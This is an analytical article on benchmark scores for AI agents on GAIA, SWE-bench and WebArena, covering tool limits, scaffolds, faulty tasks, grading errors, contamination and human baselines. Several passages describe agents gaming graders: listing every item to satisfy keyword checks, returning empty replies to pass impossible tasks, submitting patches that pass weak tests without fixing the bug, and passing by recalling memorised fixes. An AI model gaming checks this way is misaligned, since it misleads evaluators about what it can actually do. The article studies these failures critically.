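A Level 2 question comes with a photograph of a pint of ice cream. It asks how far the butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, as Wikipedia reported that standard in 2020. The answer is +4.6.

To answer the question, a system needs an image-reading tool to get the pint's fat content from the photograph. It also needs a browser that can reach a page's history, to find the Wikipedia article and open its 2020 version, which may differ from the current one. It then has to express both quantities in the same terms, subtract one from the other and round the result to one decimal place. The arithmetic is easy, and a person with a phone could do the whole task in a few minutes.

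In the 2023 setup, the researchers could turn on Advanced Data Analysis to open an uploaded file or plugins to browse the web, but not both. For this question, GPT-4 might have remembered the federal standard and needed only the photograph. Otherwise, it would have lacked a necessary tool, however well it reasoned. Mialon and colleagues do not report how many questions had this problem.

### What caused the failures

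GPT-4 on its own failed many questions because it could not open files or view images. Missing tools explain less of the plugin score. In one published run, Advanced Data Analysis correctly totaled a fast-food chain's food sales from a spreadsheet, leaving out drinks, so GPT-4 could handle at least some files in the right mode. Unstable plugins and the limit of three at a time probably lowered the score further, but nobody measured by how much.

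GPT-4 also got some questions wrong that needed no tools. One Level 1 puzzle describes a Rubik's cube that has been taken apart, lists which pieces have been found, and asks for the colors of the missing one. GPT-4 correctly noted that all the red pieces opposite the orange ones had been found, but then contradicted this by answering red and yellow. The right answer was green and white. According to Mialon and colleagues, GPT-4 and other assistants struggled with puzzles in general.

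Unlike the plugin setup, AutoGPT let GPT-4 choose its own tools in a loop, yet overall it did hardly better than GPT-4 with no tools. On Level 2 it answered one question out of 245 correctly, while GPT-4 alone averaged about six. The tools and the loop therefore seem to have made GPT-4 miss some questions that it could have answered immediately. AutoGPT also took an average of 7.6 minutes on a Level 1 question, compared with about 11 seconds for GPT-4 alone.

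Mialon and colleagues describe AutoGPT's results as disappointing even on Level 1, though in their table it beat GPT-4 on its own at that level. They suspected the prompt and settings AutoGPT used with GPT-4 were at fault, and said it needed a new evaluation. Unfamiliarity with the program probably does not explain the results, because one member of the team worked at AutoGPT.

Longer tasks also lowered scores, but the drop between levels was too steep for length alone to explain. *Sibyl* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports how many steps people took on the questions in GAIA's public validation set, and its figures average 5.4 steps for Level 1, 8.0 for Level 2 and 13.0 for Level 3. If every step had the same chance of success, the 30.3% that GPT-4 with plugins scored on Level 1 would imply a chance of about 80% per step. It would then have scored about 17% on Level 2 and 6% on Level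 3, instead of 9.7% and zero. This rough calculation suggests that the individual steps were harder at the higher levels, or that the available tools covered fewer of them. Level 2 questions generally need a combination of tools, which the plugin menu handled worst.

The failures cannot be divided more precisely among these causes because OpenAI did not provide detailed logs of tool calls, which Mialon and colleagues say a finer analysis would require. They could not tell from a wrong answer alone whether a plugin had returned an error, they had picked the wrong plugin, or GPT-4 had found the right page and misread it.

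### No credit for a nearly correct chain

GAIA's grader allows small formatting differences in the final answer, so "$89706.00" matches 89706.00 and "Orange, White" matches "orange, white". GPT-4 was also given formatting instructions, such as to leave out articles and abbreviations. Mialon and colleagues found that models of its level followed them easily, so GPT-4 probably lost few points to formatting, unlike the models tested on SWE-bench.

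A small factual error was penalized much more heavily. Hugging Face's *Our Transformers Code Agent beats the GAIA benchmark!* (2024) discusses a question that asks which fruits in a painting called "Embroidery from Uzbekistan" were on an ocean liner's breakfast menu in October 1949. The liner is identified only as one later used as a floating prop in the film *The Last Voyage*. The answer has to list the fruits clockwise, as they appear in the painting, starting from 12 o'clock. A system that identified the ship, found the menu and located the painting, but then missed one fruit or listed the right fruits in the wrong order, would get no more credit than a system that had refused to try.

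GAIA deliberately grades only the final answer, because different routes can lead to it and there is no obvious way to grade the steps in between. GPT-4 scored zero on Level 3, but its attempts could have ranged from hopeless to correct except for one mistake near the end. SWE-bench's hidden tests showed that most of Claude 2's failed patches had made no progress on the bug, but GAIA has no comparable record. A model can also get full credit on GAIA without doing the steps if it remembers or guesses the answer.

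### Better scaffolds for GPT-4-class models

Developers soon built new scaffolds for GAIA. Hugging Face, which hosts the benchmark, lists official scores on the public validation set in its *GAIA release*. The other results come from the private test set. The released validation set has 165 questions and the test set has 301. Each count differs by one from the original paper's.

| System and date of entry or publication | Model | Validation set | Test set |
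|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold, Nov 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 9.7% | 6.7% |
| Warm-up Act, Feb 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 17.6% | – |
| FRIDAY, Jan 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 34.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoGen team, Mar 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 39.4% | 32.3% |
| AgentIM v1.1, May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | – |
| Hugging Face code agent, July 2024 | GPT-4o | 44.2% | 33.3% |
| Sibyl, July 2024 | GPT-4o, text only | 40.0% | 34.6% |

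The score for GPT-4 with plugins, 14.6%, is missing because it belongs to neither set. Later papers often include it in tables for both sets.

The clearest comparison of a model with and without tools comes from FRIDAY, an agent described in *OS-Copilot* (2024). FRIDAY divides a question into subtasks and looks in its memory for a suitable tool for each one. If it finds none, it writes one in Python. The model then checks whether the subtask succeeded. If not, the agent corrects its work and tries again, up to three times. FRIDAY used the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the version available when GAIA came out. On the GAIA test set, that model correctly answered 20 questions without tools and 73 with FRIDAY.

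Before the test, FRIDAY had practiced on the validation set and added nine tools to its original four. Without this practice, it answered 65 test questions, or 21.6%, so most of the gain did not depend on the practice. Its developers attribute FRIDAY's lead over AutoGPT to the way it criticizes and refines its own work. That is plausible, but they did not test FRIDAY without self-criticism, and AutoGPT had run on the older GPT-4.

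The next large improvement came from a team of agents built with AutoGen, Microsoft's software for combining several agents. Microsoft's *AutoGen Update* describes four members: a general assistant, a terminal for running code, a web browser, and an orchestrator that directed the others. The orchestrator could use both code and browsing, while the people who tested the plugins had to choose between them. The team answered 32.3% of the test questions, including seven at Level 3. The results list the team's model only as GPT-4 Turbo, which by March 2024 could have been a slightly newer version than FRIDAY's.

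Hugging Face reused AutoGen's browser and file reader and added a tool for questions about images. Its agent wrote its actions as Python code and passed web searches to a second agent, which returned only the useful findings. The developers noticed that the score rose when they hid the previous plan from the model each time it made a new one, and thought this was because the model otherwise tended to reuse the old plan. The browser still could not load many pages properly or get past cookie notices, so missing tools still lowered the score.

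If the original GPT-4 could have matched the AutoGen team's 32.3% on GAIA, a better scaffold would have removed about a fifth of its failures. But it might have scored lower, since GPT-4 Turbo was already slightly better without tools. Even the AutoGen team's system failed about two thirds of the questions.

### Reading the later scores with care

All four scaffolds with scores on both sets did worse on the test set, by 5 to 11 percentage points. Developers can check a system against the public validation answers while building it, and FRIDAY collected tools from those questions. But GPT-4 Turbo without a scaffold also did worse on the test set, and nobody had tuned it for GAIA, so the validation questions may be a little easier. *Agent KB* (2025) notes that most earlier work reports validation scores.

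Repeated attempts can also inflate these scores. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) corrects a validation score of 77.6% for a commercial agent called Leni. The Level 1 part of that score had counted the best of three attempts at each question. With one attempt per question, Leni scored 75.2%.

Scores also vary by chance. Wang and colleagues ran Sibyl three times on the validation set without its final step, a majority vote over several answers, and it scored 40.6%, 34.5% and 35.2%. *Magentic-One* (2024) gives margins of error of more than five points either way for test-set scores. The test-set differences between AutoGen, Hugging Face and Sibyl are therefore too small to show which scaffold was best, although all three are clearly above the 2023 scores.

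Sibyl's abstract attributes its result to GPT-4, but the experiments used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. An earlier version of Sibyl with GPT-4 Turbo scored 29.7% on the validation set, ten points lower than the GPT-4o version. Both the scaffold and the model may have changed between versions, so the gain cannot be attributed to either one.

Scores from late 2024 onward are not comparable with those from 2023, because developers began to add stronger models to their systems. Magentic-One, another team of agents from Microsoft, scored 37.0% on the validation set with GPT-4o and 46.1% when some of its agents used o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The version with o1 scored 38.0% on the test set, where a rival system called omne, also using o1, scored 40.5%. These results provide little evidence of what GPT-4 could have done with better tools.

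By June 2026, a system described in *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026) had correctly answered 281 of the 301 test questions, or 93.4%. At most 20 questions can therefore be unanswerable or have a wrong answer in the key, far too few to explain the low scores of 2023.

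## Faulty tasks and faulty grading

A benchmark score is the share of runs that the grader accepted. Rejecting a correct solution (a false negative) lowers the score, and accepting a wrong one (a false positive) raises it. Reviewers have found many errors of both kinds in SWE-bench and WebArena.

### A reasonable fix that fails the test

One SWE-bench task comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a function accepted a setting called `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether they were missing something. The scikit-learn developers kept the setting and added a warning that it had no effect and would stop being accepted in a later version. A programmer who read the user's question might instead remove the setting or make the function obey it.

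OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces the hidden test, which passes only if the function issues a warning in the developers' exact words, beginning "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22". The issue does not mention a warning. The developers chose the wording in the pull request discussion, which a model cannot see, so it would have had to guess two sentences word for word.

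One task from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, has a fair test. A user reported that a function crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the hidden test checks that the function now returns the right expression for that input, regardless of how the model fixed the crash.

Vague issues cause a similar problem, because the tests may accept only one of several reasonable interpretations. OpenAI also found that the environment for running the tests was hard to set up reliably, so a test could fail because of the Python version, for example, regardless of the patch.

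### What 93 developers found

OpenAI was using SWE-bench in its safety testing to track how well its models could work on their own, and faulty tasks could have led it to underestimate the models. It worked with 93 Python developers to review a random 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled.

Three developers reviewed each task separately. They rated the severity of two possible problems from 0 to 3: an issue that was too vague, and tests for the fix that would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant the problem was serious enough to discard the task. They could also report other major faults.

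At least one reviewer rated the issue as seriously underspecified in 38.3% of the tasks, and the tests as seriously unfair in 61.1%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks in all. The first two figures add up to 99.4%, so at least 31% of the tasks must have had both problems.

These percentages are high partly because one objection out of three was enough to remove a task. Suppose that each reviewer objected to the tests in 27% of cases, independently of the other two. The chance of at least one objection would then be

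1 − (1 − 0.27)³ = 61%

Real reviewers probably agreed more often than this, so each must have objected to more than 27% of the tasks. Some of the 61.1% may still have been passable, because a test that rejects some valid solutions may accept others, including the most obvious one. OpenAI chose the strict rule to be confident about the tasks that remained, and says that the rule probably removed too many.

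About 540 tasks survived. OpenAI published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the longer tasks as it could.

### Was the cleaned set just easier?

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o with the Agentless procedure resolved 16% of the original SWE-bench tasks and 33.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI ran each scaffold once, with default or documented settings. Xia and colleagues, who developed Agentless, reported 38.8% on the same 500 Verified tasks.

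The score could have doubled simply because SWE-bench Verified is easier. It has a larger share of tasks that the reviewers expected a developer to finish quickly, and a model should do better on easier tasks even if every task in both sets is fair.

To check this, OpenAI grouped the tasks by the reviewers' time estimates and compared success rates within each group. If an agent solves 30% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, it will score 20% on a set that is half easy and 25% on a set that is three-quarters easy, but its success rate within each group will not change. OpenAI saw roughly this pattern when it compared the original benchmark with SWE-bench Lite, whose creators had selected easier tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, success rates also rose within the groups, most clearly in the two easiest, which contained most of the tasks. The easier mix therefore cannot explain the whole increase.

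The check is limited because the bands are broad and the reviewers estimated the time as if the task had no faults. A vague issue may also be hard without being unfair. Developers often receive vague reports and work out what the user needs, but they can ask questions, which a model taking this test cannot do.

### Flaws that survived the review

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, those that the company's reasoning model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

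They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or 82.

| Main flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for behavior the issue does not describe | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

In one task, a user of pylint, a tool for checking Python code, asked for its diagrams to show type information. The developers' solution included a new helper function, `get_annotation`. The issue does not mention that name, but the test file imports the function, so the tests cannot run if the model gave it another name or solved the problem without it.

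Another task comes from a sympy pull request that fixed three separate problems with one function. The task description mentions only one of the problems, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI saw models correctly fix the described problem and then fail the tests for the other two.

OpenAI audited only the tasks that o3, a strong model, did not pass reliably. Flaws are more likely in those tasks, so the 59.4% does not apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500. Some of the 362 unaudited tasks may also have flaws, but o3 passed them reliably, so they were at least possible to pass.

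OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible". Yet Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, which leaves only about 15 failures, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have guessed what the tests required, or it may have remembered the solutions. GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter with that name in about version 4.1.

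OpenAI then used GPT-5 to send three other models different prompts about each task, for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of some issues or fixes. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new code and the exact line numbers of the change.

Claude Opus 5's score is therefore weaker evidence that the tests are fair than it seems. A model that has seen the developers' solution can pass a test that would reject an equally good solution written from scratch.

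### How far the 1.96% could rise

Faulty tasks could have hidden some of Claude 2's ability in 2023, and OpenAI's review makes it possible to put a limit on how much. Let *s* be the reported score and *u* the share of tasks that no model could pass. If all the successes came from the remaining tasks, the score on those tasks alone is

*s* / (1 − *u*)

If the 68.3% of tasks that OpenAI removed were all impossible, which is an extreme assumption, Claude 2's 45 successes would be out of roughly 727 fair tasks instead of 2,294. Its score would rise from 1.96% to about 6.2%.

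GPT-4o's results suggest that the real effect was smaller. If the removed tasks had all been impossible, its 16% would have become about 50% on the cleaned set, but it scored 33.2%. The tasks kept after the review made up 31.7% of the original set, so passing 33.2% of them accounts for only about 10.5 of GPT-4o's original 16 percentage points. The other 5.5 points must have come from removed tasks, so it seems to have passed about 8% of those.

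| Assumption | Claude 2's score |
|---|---|
| As reported | 1.96% |
| Cleaning helps Claude 2 in the same proportion as GPT-4o | 4.1% |
| Every removed task was impossible | 6.2% |
| Every removed task was impossible, and so were 16.4% of the rest | 7.4% |

The last row adds the flaws from the 2026 audit. Even then, Claude 2 failed more than 92% of the fair tasks. If every removed task was impossible, its 4.8% score with the oracle files would rise to about 15%.

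The same calculation gives a rough limit on how many of Claude 2's failures the faulty tasks could have caused. At a true success rate of 6.2%, Claude 2 would have resolved about 142 issues in a benchmark with no faults, 97 more than it did. Those 97 are about 4% of its 2,249 failures. The faulty tasks therefore had a large relative effect on the score, because the score was so low, but they explain very few of the failures.

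### Errors in WebArena's answers and checks

WebArena's checks can go wrong in several ways. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes one such case, a task that asks the agent to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The reference answer is that the website cannot sort by rating and the category has too many products. One agent bought a product with a 100% rating, which looks like a success, but the grader counted it as a failure.

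Miyai and colleagues were building a harder benchmark on the same websites and wanted to know how high a score on the original could go. They ran agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 684 tasks that remained after they excluded the map tasks. They then reviewed the 229 tasks that all three agents failed and found faults in about 134. In 75 of these, the task or its answer was wrong or ambiguous, and in the other 59 there was a problem with the grading. Some tasks, for example, required an exact match but did not tell the agent to return only the answer.

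The reviewers concluded that scores would level off at around 80%. This is an estimate of what those three agents could achieve, since an agent can pass a faulty task by guessing the expected answer. The reviewers also could not find faults in tasks that at least one agent had passed.

In *Surfer 2*, Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025) corrected 71 of the 812 tasks while testing an agent made by their company, H Company. Some corrections changed the result, such as replacing "24 orders" with "21 orders", while others only fixed spelling. The agent scored 69.6% with the corrections and 67.4% without them, a difference of about 18 tasks. So the number of errors in a benchmark can overstate their effect on the score.

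The most complete review is *WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025), which audited all 812 WebArena tasks. It clarified ambiguous instructions, repaired graders and replaced simple text matching with comparisons that recognise different ways of writing the same value. For tasks that change something on a site, its graders check the site's stored data. On the one agent tested, these changes reduced false negatives by about 11%, though it is unclear whether this means percentage points or a share of the original false negatives.

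### Checking failed runs by hand

Two studies from 2026 looked at individual runs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models judged every run from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people separately judged 104 of the runs, including every one on which the models had disagreed. According to the final labels, 15.3% of the benchmarks' verdicts were wrong. Most of these were false negatives, and the rest came from broken tasks.

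Only 23 of the runs came from WebArena, and the grader had wrongly failed five of them (21.7%). In one, the agent had correctly listed the five posts, among a forum's top ten, that recommended a single book. With so few runs, the true share of wrongly failed runs could plausibly be from about 10% to 42%. The judgments were also difficult. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, one of the models marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, while one of the human groups marked 20.2% as wrong.

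*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 in four setups on 165 of WebArena's tasks. It reviewed every failure and changed the verdict only if the final answer or the state of the website, not just the agent's own claim of success, showed that the agent had completed the task.

| GPT-5.5 setup | Grader accepted | Reviewers accepted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
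| 15 steps | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 5.5 points |
| 15 steps, with written guidance | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 7.3 points |
| 25 steps | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 8.5 points |
| 25 steps, with written guidance | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 7.3 points |

The grader had therefore missed between 16% and 25% of the successful runs. This often happened because a correct answer was in the wrong format or because the final check did not detect a change to the website.

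Gan and colleagues did not review the runs that the grader accepted, so their corrections could only raise the score. The scores are also surprisingly low for GPT-5.5. AgentOccam reached 43.1% with GPT-4 Turbo, though that was on the full benchmark and with some graders repaired. GPT-5.5's setup probably lowered its scores, and may also have affected which kinds of grading errors occurred.

### Credit for wrong or empty answers

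Graders can also accept wrong answers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that WebArena overstated agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. One task is to find how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the language model used as a judge accepted it.

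If the grader only looks for certain words, an agent can pass by listing everything on the page without knowing which item is right. Andreux and colleagues counted 176 tasks with this kind of check and only 45 that required an exact match. They replaced both checks with a majority vote of five language-model judgments, partly to stop agents from getting credit for such lists.

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent can also pass WebArena's impossible tasks by doing nothing, because the judge accepts an empty reply where the reference answer is "N/A". This explains little of GPT-4's best score, which was still 13.0% on the feasible tasks alone.

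The revised benchmark makes this kind of credit harder to get. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena Verified* website, an agent must report what kind of work it did and give a specific status, such as "not found" or "permission denied".

SWE-bench accepts some wrong patches because its tests do not cover enough cases. Zhu and colleagues describe a task from seaborn, a library for drawing charts, where a function failed on data with missing values. One agent's patch removed the missing *x* values and the missing *y* values separately, and stopped with an error if the two lists had different lengths. In real data, often only one of the two values is missing from a row, but in the test both were missing from the same rows, so the patch passed. Earlier work they cite found that agents could pass without fixing the issue on about 5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 8% of SWE-bench Lite tasks. This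 raised scores by only around 2%.

*SWE-Bench+* (2024) reports a much larger effect. It examined the issues that SWE-agent had resolved with GPT-4 Turbo on the full benchmark. In about 33% of them, the solution appeared in the issue or its comments, and in 31% the tests were too weak to show that the patch was correct. Excluding these cases lowered the resolve rate from 12.47% to 3.97%.

That drop probably overstates the problem. The standard prompt includes the original issue but not the later comments, so a solution in the comments would not have helped the model. Users also often suggest a fix when they report a bug, and applying it is a normal part of a developer's job, though success on such a task is weak evidence that the model could have found the fix itself. If the same share of Claude 2's successes in 2023 had been problem cases, its score would have fallen from 1.96% to about 0.6%.

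### Had the 2023 models seen the answers?

SWE-bench uses public code, so the models of 2023 could also have seen some of the fixes during training. Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing results on issues from before 2023 with results on issues from 2023. With the oracle files, GPT-4 resolved 1.96% of the older issues (coincidentally the same as Claude 2's headline score) and none of the newer ones.

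This looks like memorization, but the numbers are tiny. GPT-4 had resolved ten issues out of 574, and the percentages imply that about 510 of these were older and 64 were from 2023. At a success rate of 1.96%, it would be expected to resolve only one of the 64, and the chance of resolving none is

(1 − 0.0196)⁶⁴ = 28%

The other models showed little difference between the two periods. The start of 2023 was also a poor dividing line for GPT-4. Most of its training data ended in September 2021, so many of the "older" issues were new to it as well. The comparison therefore gives almost no evidence about whether the models had seen the fixes. Even if they had seen many of them, they could rarely reproduce them.

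### What the grading errors mean for GPT-4's 14%

The error rates from the later WebArena audits do not apply directly to GPT-4. In Dong and colleagues' small sample, the grader had wrongly failed 21.7% of the failed runs. At that rate, about 151 of GPT-4's 695 failed runs would have been correct, compared with the 117 runs the grader accepted. The grader would then have rejected most of GPT-4's correct work, which is unlikely. A weaker agent produces fewer correct results, so fewer of its failures are grading mistakes.

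It makes more sense to ask how often the grader rejects a correct run. Let *t* be the true success rate, *f* the share of correct runs that the grader rejects, and *g* the share of wrong runs that it accepts. The reported score *s* is then

*s* = *t* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *t*) × *g*

which gives

*t* = (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *f* − *g*)

The table applies this to GPT-4's score of 14.41%. The values of *f* come from Gan and colleagues' lowest and highest results. The values of *g* are illustrative, though close to the range of overstatement that Zhu and colleagues estimated.

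| | No wrong runs accepted | 2% accepted | 5% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5% of correct runs rejected | 17.1% | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| 24.6% of correct runs rejected | 19.1% | 16.9% | 13.4% |

The two kinds of error partly cancel out, and the true rate could be slightly above or below the reported one. GPT-4 may have broken the answer format more often than GPT-5.5 did, which would make *f* higher. But GPT-4 could have really completed 30% of the tasks only if the grader rejected more than half of its correct runs, even if the grader never accepted a wrong one.

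## Where the human baselines came from

Agents' 2023 scores looked low partly because people scored much higher, with 92% on GAIA and 78% on WebArena. GAIA's human score was a by-product of checking the questions, and WebArena's came from about five hours of work by students. SWE-bench had no human score.

### GAIA's 92%

Mialon and colleagues had one person write each question and record the answer, then had two others answer it independently to check that it was unambiguous. The annotators were paid workers from the company Surge AI, all based in the United States. They were not specialists in the subjects of the questions, but all seem to have had university degrees, and 17% had doctorates.

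The team put 623 new questions through this check, which produced 1,246 answers.

| The two new annotators | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both agreed with the question's writer | 55% |
| One agreed and the other did not | 27% |
| Neither agreed | 18% |

A question counted as valid if both annotators agreed with the writer, or if one agreed and the other had simply made a mistake. This was true of 68% of the questions: the whole first group and about half of the second. The team corrected or removed the rest. The human score is the share of correct answers on the valid questions alone. The rounded percentages give

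(2 × 55 + 13) / (2 × 68) = 90%

which is close to the reported 92%.

### How much the selection could have raised the score

This method leaves out every question that both annotators got wrong, even if the question was fair but hard. Each valid question therefore has at least one correct answer out of two, so the human score could not have been lower than 50%. The team also had to decide whether each disagreement came from an annotator's mistake or a flaw in the question, and whenever it attributed one to the question, a wrong answer was left out of the score.

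If the two annotators' mistakes were independent, the effect would be tiny. Let *p* be the chance that a person answers a fair question correctly. At least one of two people gets it right with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², so the score on the questions that survive is

*p* / [1 − (1 − *p*)²] = 1 / (2 − *p*)

A score of 92% then implies that *p* is about 91%. Fewer than 1% of the fair questions would have been failed by both annotators, so leaving those out would barely change the score.

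Real mistakes are probably not independent, because a hard question can defeat both people. The data still put a limit on the effect. Suppose that all 623 questions were fair and every disagreement was a human error. The score would then be the share of all 1,246 answers that matched the writer's:

(2 × 55 + 27) / 200 = 68.5%

The true figure must be higher than this, since some of the questions were ambiguous. For example, a question might omit which version of a web page to use, even though the answer differs between versions.

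The selection was strongest at Level 3, the hardest level, where only 47% of the questions were valid as first written, compared with 75% at Level 1. The annotators scored 87% on the valid Level 3 questions. Even if they had got all the others wrong, they would have scored about 41% on all the Level 3 questions, whereas GPT-4 with plugins got none right.

The human score also seems to leave out part of the final benchmark. About 424 of the 623 questions were valid as written, but GAIA has 466. If all 466 came from this batch, about 42 were corrected questions that the 92% does not cover. Even if people had failed all 42, they would have scored about 84% on the whole set.

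People may also have had a more forgiving grader. In the example that Mialon and colleagues print, the annotator's form records "my answer matches the correct answer", which suggests that a person compared the answers, whereas GPT-4's were graded automatically. *GAIA-Verified* (anivenu, 2026), a developer's audit of the 165 public questions, found 27 to be defective. Two of these have a reference answer that includes an article such as "the", although GAIA's prompt forbids articles and its grader does not ignore them. A model that followed the prompt would fail both questions, but a person comparing the answers by eye would probably accept its answers.

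Most of the 27 defects came from the wording of the questions or from changes to the web since 2023, so equally capable people taking the test today would probably score somewhat lower than the original annotators.

### WebArena's 78.24%

Zhou and colleagues asked five computer science graduate students to do one task from each of 170 of the benchmark's 241 templates. The students averaged 110 seconds per task. Their success rates correspond exactly to whole numbers of tasks if each task was attempted once.

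| Type of task | Tasks | Completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 79 | 59 | 74.68% |
| Other tasks | 91 | 74 | 81.32% |
| All | 170 | 133 | 78.24% |

The 133 successes include all seven of the impossible tasks. On the feasible tasks the students scored 77.3%.

With so few tasks, chance alone gives the score a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Only five students did the tasks, 34 each if they shared them equally, so one careless or unusually skilled student could have changed the score noticeably.

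Half of the 37 failures came from misreading the request or leaving the work incomplete. One student gave the travel distance when the task asked for the travel time. Others gave a customer's name but not the email address, or filled in only some of a product's details. In the other half, the students' actions were further off target. Without the first kind of failure, they would have scored about 89%. The 78% therefore reflects how these students did when working quickly, and is probably well below what a careful person could achieve.

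The figure may be too high for people who know less about computers, since everyone tested had a technical background. Zhou and colleagues point out that many tasks need specialist knowledge. An average user may not know that a merge request is a proposed change to a code project, or how to add a product through a web store's admin pages. The researchers chose tasks whose results are easy to imagine, but most people may not be able to do them.

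The students worked from largely the same instructions as the model, including the sentence about impossible tasks. GPT-4's score with that sentence, 11.70%, is therefore the fairer comparison, and it makes the gap about 67 points instead of 64.

### Why SWE-bench had no human score

Every task in SWE-bench has a human solution because Jimenez and colleagues selected tasks that had one, so these solutions don't establish a human score of 100%. They started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept the 2,294 that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that came with at least one test that only the fixed code passed. These criteria excluded issues that developers had tried and failed to fix, and the developers' own fixes passed the tests by definition. Jimenez and colleagues recruited no one to attempt the tasks.

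The original developers also worked under different conditions from the agents. They could discuss the problem with the user who reported it, and they often wrote the tests themselves. Reviewers could ask for changes before accepting the fix. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) notes that agents in its study could not revise their work in response to feedback. As the title suggests, a merged fix has also met a higher standard than a patch that only passes the tests.

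A fair human baseline would give an engineer only the issue and the code, then run the hidden tests on the engineer's fix. That engineer would have faced the same faulty tests as the models. If every task that OpenAI's reviewers later removed had been impossible, even a perfect engineer would have scored only 31.7% on the original benchmark. The real ceiling must be higher, since GPT-4o seems to have passed some of the removed tasks.

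Measuring a rough human score would not have been very expensive. At $100 an hour, one hour on each of 200 issues would cost $20,000, plus the cost of the engineers' time learning the codebases.

### How long the fixes would take

The nearest substitute is an estimate of how long the tasks would take. Developers who reviewed 1,699 of the tasks for OpenAI estimated that 77.8% of them would take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

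The exact question is in OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*. It asks how long an experienced engineer would need to understand the problem, arrive at a solution and write the code. The reviewers chose among four ranges:

| Estimated time | Example in the instructions |
|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | Adding some checks to a function |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | A small change that needs some thought |
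| 1 to 4 hours | Rewriting much of a function, or editing several files |
| Over 4 hours | An obscure problem that needs research and over 100 changed lines |

The estimates are probably too low for someone starting from nothing. The reviewers imagined an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the codebase, and they did not count those hours. If an issue was too vague to solve, they could assume that someone had clarified it. They had also read the real fix and its tests before estimating, which usually makes a bug look easier.

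OpenAI adds that the estimates assume an engineer who can find the solution, and that it expects a typical engineer to solve fewer than 100% of the tasks. An estimated time cannot be converted into a success rate, because one engineer might spot the cause of a bug and fix it in 20 minutes, while another might never fix it.

The cleaned benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has an even larger share of short tasks. The research group Epoch AI reports that the reviewers estimated 39% of its tasks would take under 15 minutes and another 52% would take under an hour. They estimated more than four hours for only three of the 500 tasks.

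The estimates show that most SWE-bench tasks are fairly small jobs by professional standards. Claude 2 was failing at routine maintenance, and a few very long tasks cannot explain its score.

### Did people and models take the same test?

On GAIA and WebArena, people and GPT-4 received the same kinds of task but worked under different conditions.

| | People on GAIA | GPT-4 on GAIA | People on WebArena | GPT-4 on WebArena |
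|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Browsers, spreadsheets, image and sound tools, code | Code mode or up to three plugins | A web browser | A text outline of each page |
| Time per task | 7 to 18 minutes on average, depending on level | About half a minute at Levels 1 and 2 | 110 seconds on average | Up to 30 actions |
| Practice | Probably many similar questions | None | About 34 tasks each, if shared equally | Two worked examples |
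| Attempts | One by each of two people, averaged | Apparently one | One | One |

On GAIA, the most important difference between the annotators and GPT-4 was probably their tools. The annotators could combine a browser with a spreadsheet or an image tool, while GPT-4 could not use its code mode and plugins together. On WebArena, the students could presumably see each page as its designers intended.

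The annotators spent 6.8 minutes per GAIA question at Level 1 and 10.5 minutes at Level 2, while GPT-4 with plugins spent 39 seconds and 32 seconds. Computers can read much faster than people, so these times are not comparable measures of effort.

The people also benefited from practice. A student who had found the sales reports once could go straight back to them in a later task, but GPT-4 started every task with no memory of the others. Unlike some later agent scores, neither human score counts the best of several tries, so repeated attempts did not inflate them.

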